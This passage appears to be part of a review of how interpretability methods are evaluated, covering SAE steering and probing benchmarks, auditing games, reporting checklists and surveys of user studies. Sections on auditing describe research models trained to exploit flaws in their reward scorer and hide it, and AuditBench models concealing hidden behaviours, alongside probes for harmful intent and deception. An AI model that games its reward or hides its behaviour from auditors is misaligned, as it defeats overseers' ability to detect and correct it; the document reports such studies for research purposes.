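| LoReFT (fine-tunes the model's internal activity) | 0.741 | not tested |
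| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both jobs) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means (average activity with the concept, minus average without) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

At least 83% of the SAE-steered answers scored zero, because their average was 0.165 and the lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on every criterion. By the same reasoning, at least a tenth of the answers produced by prompting scored zero.

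The detection test seems easier. Counting words, without looking inside the model, beat the SAE features by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues note that word counting can exploit statistical biases in text written by a language model, and a language model wrote their test passages. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may not be much use for controlling it.

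Part of the SAE result may be due to poor labels. A language model had labelled the features, and Wu and colleagues say such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. When they used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They also filtered out features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though it still didn't match prompting.

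The scores aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on their own concepts, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. A cleaner test would run prompting, LoRA and the selected features on the same new concepts.

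When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features and their published labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. So prompting remains ahead, and SAE features with off-the-shelf labels still steer badly. But AxBench's score for SAEs probably underestimates what carefully selected features can do. The judge may also have affected the results, since Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched the concept but scored zero on concept inclusion.

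Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting may seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That training might explain why prompting works better, but someone who needs to control a model has no reason to ignore the method it was trained for. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in production.

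### Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs had failed at a task the team had expected to suit them. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even if the request included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its safety training. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 requests to a Gemma model and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The data also included requests that only looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

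An ordinary linear probe generalized better to new requests than probes restricted to a few SAE features. The team had expected the reverse, because they thought a restricted probe would learn the concept itself, while a linear probe might also learn accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe that used about 20 did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones.

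The researchers then trained their SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. The probe's AUROC on the new requests was 0.04–0.05 lower than with the original activity, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

The test was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The baseline's AUROC of 0.999 left almost no room for another method to do better, though the researchers would have counted it as a good sign if SAEs had come close. The researchers had also used SAEs to improve the baseline's training data. While looking at SAE features that differed between the harmful and harmless training requests, they found one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear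 probe would presumably have learned them too.

Other studies mostly found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in the data, the one task where SAEs had helped the DeepMind team. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They cite one exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

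The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, citing negative results from several groups and known flaws in the features. That seems reasonable given all the evidence, though one task with a near-perfect baseline wouldn't have justified it.

### Seeds, models and sizes

AxBench also shows how a result can weaken with scale. On the smaller Gemma model, ReFT-r1's steering score was about 80% of prompting's. On the larger one it was only 48%, mainly because prompting worked much better there. A paper that tested only the smaller model could have reported that the two methods were nearly equal.

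Results can also depend on choices made during tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on one layer of the model and held out another layer for the final test. This takes little extra work, and more researchers could do it.

The random seed is a particular worry for SAEs because changing it can change which features they learn, as Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. An average score can hide this problem, because two SAEs can score equally well with quite different features. If a monitoring system relied on one feature to detect deception, a retrained SAE might not contain that feature.

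One way to measure this is to train two SAEs with different seeds, match each feature in the first to its closest feature in the second, and report the share of matches with a cosine similarity above, say, 0.8. The researchers could then repeat the intended task with the matched features.

### From compiled models to production audits

A test can be fair and still resemble nothing that happens in practice. More realistic tests come at a price, because researchers know less about the right answer:

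| Test | What is known in advance | Who looks | What may not transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled model | The entire mechanism | Software that compares the method's answer with the program | Trained weights are far messier than compiled ones |
| Planted backdoor | The trigger and its effect | Crowdworkers, using pictures or captions from the method | Real faults may have no single trigger |
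| Hidden objective | What the trainers tried to instil | Teams of researchers, or an AI agent | Deliberate training may leave clues that an accidental goal wouldn't |
| Production model | No certain answer | Mainly the developer's own staff | Findings may not hold for the next model |

The best-known tool for making compiled models is Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023. It converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Since researchers know exactly what the program does, they can check every step of an explanation.

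Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test of SAEs, using artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% in an easier version where all features were equally common. A method that is nearly perfect in an artificial setting may therefore do much worse when the setting is made slightly more realistic.

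Stephen Casper and others created a benchmark of planted backdoors in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each set off by a trigger. A smiley emoji, for example, made it label an image as a bullfrog. Some triggers were small patches, some were everyday objects such as forks, and some were changes of style, such as redrawing an image to look like jellybeans. Interpretability methods produced pictures meant to reveal a trigger, and crowdworkers used the pictures to try to pick the trigger from eight options.

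The crowdworkers were right 49% of the time with the best single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, by Casper, Yun and colleagues, describes a later competition to beat that 49%, in which an entry by Yun and others set a new record. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers by any method, and two of the five entries, from Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, got all four right. Styles remained hard to identify.

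A real auditor would have a harder job than the crowdworkers, who chose from a list of eight options that included the right answer. The two most successful entries also relied on methods designed to compare the faulty network with a clean one, which someone auditing a new model may not have. Casper and colleagues regard the benchmark as a basic sanity check, since many real faults won't resemble backdoors.

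Games with hidden objectives come closer to the problem that worries safety researchers. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one group trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

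This looks like strong evidence that access helps, but less clearly evidence that interpretability does. Some solutions amounted to the document search mentioned earlier, and Marks, who worked on the game, later called searching the data by meaning a good baseline. A designer could separate the two by giving some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

AuditBench, a benchmark released in 2026, turns the game into a repeatable test. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each tool helps. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only involved conversing with the model. Some tools that worked well when tested alone didn't help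 the agent. Human auditors might use the same tools better or worse, so the ranking of tools may partly reflect the agent's abilities.

Auditors of a production model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, have no complete list of its problems to check their findings against. They can confirm a suspected problem by showing that it changes the model's behaviour, but they can't count the problems they missed. Production audits are therefore the best evidence that people can use a method under real conditions, but poor evidence of how reliable it is. To estimate reliability, a developer could plant known problems in a copy of the production model and include that copy among the models its auditors examine.

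### When the baseline wins but explains nothing

A prompt can make a model talk about baseball without teaching anyone how the model represents baseball. A linear probe can detect harmful intent even though a reader can't make sense of its thousands of weights. Someone who cares about mechanisms might therefore object that these baselines outperform interpretability methods at tasks those methods were never meant for.

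A commenter on the DeepMind results developed this objection. Researchers train a linear probe on their own definition of harmful intent, but the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than the probe on the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. Capturing the model's own concept should help in that test.

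Marks also doubted that the experiment tested SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better results, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. In earlier work, he and his colleagues did this with a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. They removed the features related to gender without needing any data labelled by gender.

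Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones. But he still thinks interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other technique can.

One reply in the same discussion was that researchers should always try strong baselines, and get excited only when interpretability helps with problems that seem hard to solve without it. This answers the original objection fairly well, because if a method's value lies in understanding, that understanding should eventually let researchers do something the baseline can't. Resisting jailbreaks could be one example. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompting and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, but their steering test doesn't include users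 who try to undo the steering.

Researchers could abuse this advice by switching tasks until they find one that the baseline fails. To guard against that, they could name the task before they see any results and have the baseline tuned by someone who wants it to win.

Marks sees the most promise in problems like the fine-tuning task described earlier, where the available data can't separate wanted from unwanted reasoning. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would into interpretability. Researchers could settle this for a particular problem by giving one team interpretability tools and another team the same number of hours to collect better data.

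## What do the proposed checklists ask authors to report?

Readers can tell whether a comparison was fair only if authors report how they ran it, so several groups have proposed checklists for interpretability papers. Most date from 2026, and they overlap less than one might expect because each group was trying to fix a different problem.

### Two checklists about purpose and use

Orgad and colleagues end their paper with six items:

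1. **Goal.** Identify a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. **Audience.** Work out who might act on the findings, since developers, practitioners and policymakers may need different language and levels of detail.
3. **Concrete action.** Spell out which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. **Empirical validation.** Where possible, carry out the action and show what it does.
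5. **Realistic setting.** Use realistic scenarios, including large models and data that isn't synthetic.
6. **Actionable metrics.** Check whether the work beats baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds up across models and settings, hits its target without damaging other capabilities, and produces explanations its audience can use.

The sixth item summarizes a longer discussion of how the right metric depends on the action. If people will use the explanations to make decisions, authors should check that people do the task better with them, that people understand them, and that near-identical cases get similar explanations. In policy, a method should make oversight more feasible, for instance by costing less than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment.

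The checklist from Moshkovitz and colleagues has five questions, each with a common way to fail:

1. **Definition.** Does the paper define its goal precisely, in light of the intended use and the people involved? (Failure: a circular or undefined goal.)
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Could some experiment refute the main claim? (Failure: claims treated as axioms, without evidence.)
3. **Faithfulness.** Do the authors test whether the explanations match the model's behaviour, with tests that suit their stated aim? (Failure: a picture offered as proof.)
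4. **Application.** Do they describe a concrete real-world use? (Failure: "helps trust".)
5. **Evaluation in context.** Do people try the method in its intended setting? If that isn't possible, authors can use an automatic score that someone has validated for the task. (Failure: synthetic metrics only.)

The second list has no item for baselines, so an explanation could satisfy all five questions and still be less useful than a prompt. Faithfulness isn't among the metrics spelled out in the first list, though Orgad and colleagues discuss it at length in their paper. A method could therefore satisfy all six items and beat prompting for reasons its authors have misunderstood.

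### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Suppose people who take a vitamin live longer than people who don't. The difference measures the vitamin's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Statisticians call this an identification assumption, meaning something that must be true before we can infer a cause from the data. Measuring lifespans more precisely doesn't help if the assumption is false.

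Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers depend on such assumptions and rarely state them. Activation patching is a good example. Researchers run a model on a clean sentence and a corrupted one, then rerun the corrupted sentence with one component's activity copied from the clean run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching component k roughly as

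Δ(k) = F(corrupted sentence, k patched) − F(corrupted sentence)

where F scores the behaviour. Take the sentence from the first section, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink. Let F be how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word, and suppose it is 4 for the clean sentence and −4 for the corrupted one. If patching k raises it from −4 to 0, then Δ(k) is 4, half of the gap. It is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses k to choose the name.

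An invented example shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the activity of k consists of two numbers, c and d. The first, c, is 1 when "Mary" is correct and −1 when "John" is, but later layers don't use it. The second, d, is 0 on every ordinary sentence, though each unit added to it would make later layers increase the preference for "Mary" by 4. Component k therefore plays no part in choosing the name, which the model does elsewhere.

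The researchers don't know this. They patch a single direction in the activity, the one in which c and d rise together, because it seems to carry the name. Patching it means shifting c and d equally until their sum matches the clean run:

- clean run: (c, d) = (1, 0), with sum 1
- corrupted run: (−1, 0), with sum −1
- corrupted run after patching: (0, 1), with sum 1

The patch sets d to 1, a value it never takes on ordinary sentences, and the preference for "Mary" rises by 4. The explanation is false even though the measurement is correct. Copying c and d separately would expose the problem, because neither copy would change the preference. The new c is ignored, and d is 0 in both runs.

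The assumption that failed here is that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, which Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had shown that patching a direction can produce this kind of illusion. Lin and Liu list two more assumptions for patching, that the components studied account for all the causal pathways and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. SAEs rest on other assumptions, for example that they recover the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that assumption when they found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

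Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, to name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section of the main text, authors would list each assumption, explain why they find it plausible and give any evidence for it. For each core assumption, they would run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what they could still conclude if the key assumptions were wrong.

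The idea comes from economics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect one another to state their assumptions. It seems worth borrowing, since a reviewer can't easily challenge an assumption that nobody has written down. But disclosure alone wouldn't have revealed the patching illusion, because someone had to think of the dormant route and design an experiment. Authors can also avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. Lin and Liu accept this, and worry that the new sections could turn into boilerplate.

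### Records that others can check

Lan and colleagues begin with two papers that passed peer review despite giving contradictory accounts of how a network had learned group operations (rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock face). A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues give more specific examples than most of the other lists, though they don't claim to offer a finished set of rules. They ask authors to report their intervention operators, meaning exactly what replaced a component's activity. They also ask for thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. The auditor would also collect the random seeds and the exact model version.

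Authors should include negative controls, which are tests where the method should find nothing. If a supposed circuit still appears after someone randomizes the model's weights, the explanation fails. The explanation is also doubtful if changes outside the circuit affect the behaviour about as much as changes inside it.

For activation patching, Lan and colleagues describe a ten-step audit. Besides collecting the records, the auditor checks that the corrupted sentences still resemble ordinary text, reruns some of the results, and varies the score, the seeds and the prompts. Lan and colleagues illustrate the audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study does well on most steps, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", they find that several components that had looked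 important have little effect or the wrong effect.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 30% each and spreads the other 40% over unrelated words. If a patch raises both labels to 40%, "urgent" has become more likely, but it is still no more likely than "non-urgent". An auditor could miss this if the authors reported only that patching "restored the behaviour".

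Lan and colleagues also want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a shared platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and objections to individual plots, and trace a claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and change with them. Much of this material already exists, but it's scattered across forum comments, social media threads and chat servers, where newcomers rarely find it.

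### Two predecessors and a broader framework

Such checklists predate the current dispute. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed a standard format for describing an explanation method under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Authors can also fill it in while they develop a method.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers and organised the papers' evaluations under twelve properties, known as Co-12. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Three concern its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three concern its user (context, coherence and controllability). Correctness is close to what this reference calls faithfulness. Continuity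 means similar inputs get similar explanations, and contrastivity means an explanation helps show why the model gave this output and not another.

Authors who use Co-12 can choose which properties to test. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, covers five of the twelve. Its completeness tests keep or delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check how the prediction changes. For coherence, the researchers measure whether different explanation methods agree. This test is convenient, but methods could agree because they share a flaw, as saliency maps that follow edges do.

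The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes a more mathematical framework with five dimensions. These include attribution faithfulness, which is whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions. They also include completeness, which is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, and stability, which is whether the findings hold across new seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs. The framework also covers human interpretability, which is whether people understand and use the explanations. One way to measure this is to test how much better people predict the model's behaviour with an explanation than without one.

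The fifth dimension, causal validity, combines three scores. Two of them, for a set of components S, are

necessity = 1 − M(model without S) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S running) / M(full model)

where M measures performance. In the earlier faithfulness example, the preference for "Mary" was 4 in the full model and 3 with only the circuit running, so sufficiency is 0.75. If the preference is 2 with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.5. The circuit can do most of the job, but the model can do half of it without the circuit, so there must be another route. The third score, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested.

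In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend defining the scope and success criteria first, then choosing baselines, applying the method with varied seeds and settings, and measuring all five dimensions. They also ask authors to report every dimension, along with failures and unexplained behaviour. They call this a starting point and acknowledge that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

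### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Purpose | User | Evidence | Causal assumptions | Reproducibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokol and Flach | Function of the explanation | Intended audience | User studies or synthetic experiments | Whether users may read the explanation causally | Consistency of explanations |
| Nauta and colleagues | Only through the user's needs | Context, coherence, controllability | A test for each property chosen | None | Consistency and continuity |
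| Orgad and colleagues | A problem to solve and an action | Named audience | Effects of the action, compared with baselines | None | Results across models, settings and seeds |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Precise goal and real application | Named stakeholders, who also take part in tests | A refutable claim, a faithfulness test and a test in use | None | No separate item |
| Lin and Liu | None | None | A test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would refute each assumption | Numbered list | No separate item |
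| Lan and colleagues | Target behaviour and hypothesis | None | Interventions, baselines and negative controls | Traced for each claim | Code, data, operators, thresholds and seeds |
| Barez and colleagues | Behaviour to explain and success criteria | People who test the explanations | Scores on five dimensions, plus baselines | Tests of causal validity, but no list of assumptions | Several seeds, settings and paraphrases |

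The groups that care most about practical use require authors to report the least about causal reasoning, and vice versa. An author could satisfy Lin and Liu without naming anyone who would use the result, or satisfy Orgad and colleagues without explaining why an intervention works. Leaving out that explanation may be fine for someone who only wants the intervention, but someone who plans to rely on the explanation in a new situation needs both kinds of information.

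### What takes a paragraph and what takes an experiment

A team with finished results could complete some of these items in an afternoon. The first three items from Orgad and colleagues require only writing, as do the first and fourth questions from Moshkovitz and colleagues. The question about falsifiable claims takes almost as little work, because a refuting experiment has to be possible but nobody needs to have run it.

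The other items on these two lists need experiments unless the team has already run them. Tests of faithfulness or comparisons with a prompt may take days. Tests with people in a real setting can take months and may need a hospital or bank to cooperate.

Lin and Liu mostly require disclosure. They first say that authors must test or stress at least one core assumption, but their detailed protocol also accepts a statement of what would count against an assumption. A paper could therefore comply without a new experiment.

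The reporting standard from Lan and colleagues also asks for disclosure, which takes little work only if the team kept good records, including the seeds it used. Their negative controls and sensitivity checks require new runs, as does almost everything in the framework from Barez and colleagues after the scope and baselines have been chosen. A fact sheet can describe existing evidence, but most Co-12 properties have to be measured.

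Authors can tell readers "we haven't tested this with clinicians" in one sentence. That is useful information, but it isn't evidence about whether the method works for clinicians.

### The GPT-2 circuit under two checklists

The circuit example in the first section comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022, published at a conference in 2023), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They evaluated it by faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which roughly mean that the circuit does what the model does, leaves out nothing important and contains nothing unnecessary.

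These are verdicts under the two checklists, taking each item literally:

| Checklist | Item | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orgad and colleagues | Goal | Not met | The aim is to explain a behaviour, not to solve a specific problem outside interpretability |
| | Audience | Not met | The only evident audience is other researchers |
| | Concrete action | Not met | The work recommends no specific action |
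| | Empirical validation | Inapplicable | There is no action to validate |
| | Realistic setting | Mostly not met | The model learned the behaviour from ordinary text, but it is small and the test sentences come from templates |
| | Actionable metrics | Mostly inapplicable | There is no intervention to compare with a prompt and no outside audience to test |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Definition | Partly met | The target is precise, but the intended use is not |
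| | Falsifiable claims | Met | The circuit could have failed when run alone |
| | Faithfulness | Met | The authors intervened on the model and used several criteria |
| | Application | Inapplicable | The work aims at scientific understanding |
| | Evaluation in context | Inapplicable | There is no intended real-world setting |

The paper doesn't clearly meet any of the first six items, and it meets two of the other five. The verdicts on action and validation are based on Orgad and colleagues' own assessment, which places the paper low on both of their dimensions. But they also credit it with laying groundwork for later research on circuits. A paper can therefore fail many items on their checklist because nobody could yet act on its result, and still be good science.

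The two "inapplicable" verdicts in the second list would be "not met" without the exemption for scientific research described in the first section.

The setting is harder to classify than the table suggests. Earlier studies had often used simpler behaviours, and GPT-2 small learned this one without anyone designing it in. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, explains that it appeals to researchers because its single-token answer is easy to score and because they can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way. Those features also make the task a poor stand-in for writing a long answer. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of the prompts right, which leaves plenty of failures. A study that used the circuit to predict or repair them would have an action to validate.

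The "met" for faithfulness means that the authors tested it. Lan and colleagues describe a less favourable later test, reported in a forum comment, in which a researcher re-examined the circuit with causal scrubbing. This method swaps in activity from other inputs, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original preference for the correct name, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues want a platform to preserve results like this because a checklist completed at submission can't include them.

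Lin and Liu also apply their protocol to the circuit. The abstract would present a causal claim based on patching, and the main text would list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate a parallel route, and that the difference in preference captures the behaviour. The protocol would then require tests of the first two assumptions.

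That would be an improvement, but parts of the criticism are unfair. Lin and Liu write that the paper patched 10 heads, but its abstract reports a circuit of 26. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel routes that Makelov and colleagues raised only after the circuit paper came out. Wang and colleagues had already found a parallel route, since they reported "backup" heads that take over when researchers switch off the heads that normally copy the name, though they didn't present the absence of such a route as a numbered assumption.

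### What the lists leave undefined

Some of the disagreement is hard to see because papers use the same word with different meanings. Moshkovitz and colleagues call an explanation complete if it covers enough for its intended use. Barez and colleagues define completeness as the share of the behaviour that the components account for, while Lin and Liu require a complete circuit to include every causal route. A circuit that accounts for 90% of a behaviour might meet the first definition, score 0.9 on the second and fail the third, so an author who ticks a "completeness" box needs to specify which definition they mean.

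The checklists also mostly lack thresholds. Orgad and colleagues don't define how large a model must be, how far a method must outperform prompting, or how much damage to other capabilities is acceptable. This is understandable for such a varied field, but it lets authors choose a threshold after seeing their results. Lan and colleagues partly address this by asking authors to set a tolerance in advance, though they don't suggest how large it should be.

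Even with a formula, a specificity score depends on how many unrelated behaviours the test includes. Suppose an intervention has an effect of 3 on the target behaviour and 0.5 on each unrelated behaviour. Specificity as Barez and colleagues define it is 3/3.5, or about 0.86, with one unrelated behaviour in the test, and 3/8, or about 0.38, with ten. The intervention is the same in both cases, so the score means little unless authors agree on which behaviours to test.

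It is also unclear who would check the answers. Ordinary reviewers could tell whether a paper names an audience but would have trouble checking a negative control without rerunning it. Even disclosure can be hard to judge. Two people coded 30 papers for Lin and Liu, working from abstracts and basic details, and agreed on how far authors had disclosed their assumptions in only 57% of the papers. Detailed guidance and access to the full papers might improve agreement.

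Lan and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help with the checklist, with people verifying the output. In their demonstration, a language model checks whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item. A toy account of the GPT-2 circuit passed eight of ten items. It failed the items on repeating the analysis from different starting points and on exploring ties when deciding which components to remove. This kind of tool could remind authors of what they left out. But it checks only the written explanation and doesn't rerun the analysis, so an author could pass by claiming a control that was badly done.

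The consequences of answering "no" are even vaguer. Orgad and colleagues don't want to exclude exploratory work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five of their criteria. Neither group specifies which failures should count against acceptance. One workable rule would be to require evidence only for the claims authors make, and to let them answer "not applicable" with a reason. Reviewers would then have to check for claims that authors leave off the checklist but keep in the introduction.

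A conference or journal would have to enforce any such rule. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar venues to add their protocol to existing submission checklists. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right. The publication of their paper in ICML's 2026 proceedings doesn't make its checklist a rule for ICML authors. Lan and colleagues advise against relying on an audit system until people have tested it in practice, and they had not yet recruited users for their platform.

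These checklists are all requests, and none of the groups reports that a venue requires its list for submission. The closest thing to a trial that Orgad and colleagues describe is the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Reviewers there were evidently willing to raise the issue, but that is easier at a workshop devoted to actionability than at most other venues.

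## How far do published papers already meet these norms?

None of the groups behind these checklists scored a large sample of papers against its own list. Moshkovitz and colleagues came closest. They searched the abstracts of papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to early 2025) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, picked out the papers that mainly claimed to study explainability, 617 in all, and answered yes-or-no questions about them. These are the shares of papers for which it answered yes:

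| Claim in the paper | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Shows a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| Compares its work with existing interpretability methods | 74% |
| Tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Gives a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Runs a user study | 11% |
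| Simulates a user study | 4% |

More papers proposed a new way to score explanations than tried explanations on people.

### What the percentages count

The questions only partly match the checklists. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask authors to define precisely what they are explaining, but accept definitions that aren't mathematical, so the 11% for formal definitions probably understates how many papers would pass that item. The 11% for user studies is probably too high, since the checklist requires tests with people in the intended setting and Gemini accepted any study with real people.

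Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 76% of papers "demonstrate or discuss" a downstream impact, which is surprisingly high given their opening complaint that explanations rarely influence real work. But they had asked Gemini whether a paper claimed to show an impact through experiments, and gave debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations as examples. A paper that raised accuracy by a point on a benchmark would count, even if nobody used the method again.

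The 74% also doesn't show how many papers made the comparison that Orgad and colleagues want. Gemini was asked about comparisons with other interpretability methods, not with prompting or fine-tuning, so a paper could get a yes and still be "grading on a curve".

### How reliable the counts are

To check Gemini's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues randomly picked 25 paper-question pairs and answered each question by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%.

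Errors matter most for rare answers. If Gemini were wrong 12% of the time on every question, whatever the truth, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if no paper contained one. It reported them in slightly fewer, so its rate of false reports on this question must be below 12%, but 25 pairs spread over 20 questions are too few to show how far below. Gemini reported user studies at similar rates for all six conferences, between 9% and 11%. This is mildly reassuring, though a model that made the same mistake everywhere would also give stable results.

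Even perfect answers would describe only what authors claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues limited the questions to claims because they didn't trust a language model to judge scientific merit. So the 56% for faithfulness includes both careful interventions and tests like the ones that saliency maps passed for the wrong reasons.

The sample also fits the argument poorly. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, as distinct from models that people can understand directly. Yet Gemini classified only a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanation, and half as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. Such a model is its own explanation, so it may not need a separate faithfulness test, and a "new method" may be a new kind of model. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report the answers separately for the two groups, so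 the rate of user studies among post-hoc papers could be well above or below 11%.

### Why estimates of user studies run from under 1% to 20%

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure than 11% in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They then kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these and found that 128 included a test of an explanation method with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

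The 0.7% is a minimum, because it counts the other 18,001 papers as lacking a human study although nobody read them. The search terms, as printed, don't include "user study" or "participants", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants" would have been left out unless it also contained one of the listed phrases.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have a human study. An error that large is quite possible. If the 11% rate from the machine-learning conferences held for all of Scopus, about 2,000 of the papers would contain user studies, nearly 16 times as many as they counted. That rate may not hold, since Scopus covers many other fields, but a keyword search isn't enough to rule it out.

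Their result for the papers they did read is more useful. Of the 237 relevant papers that used human-evaluation terms in the title or abstract, 46% hadn't tested their method on anyone. Some of these had compared the method's output with labels people had written earlier. Others claimed the method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

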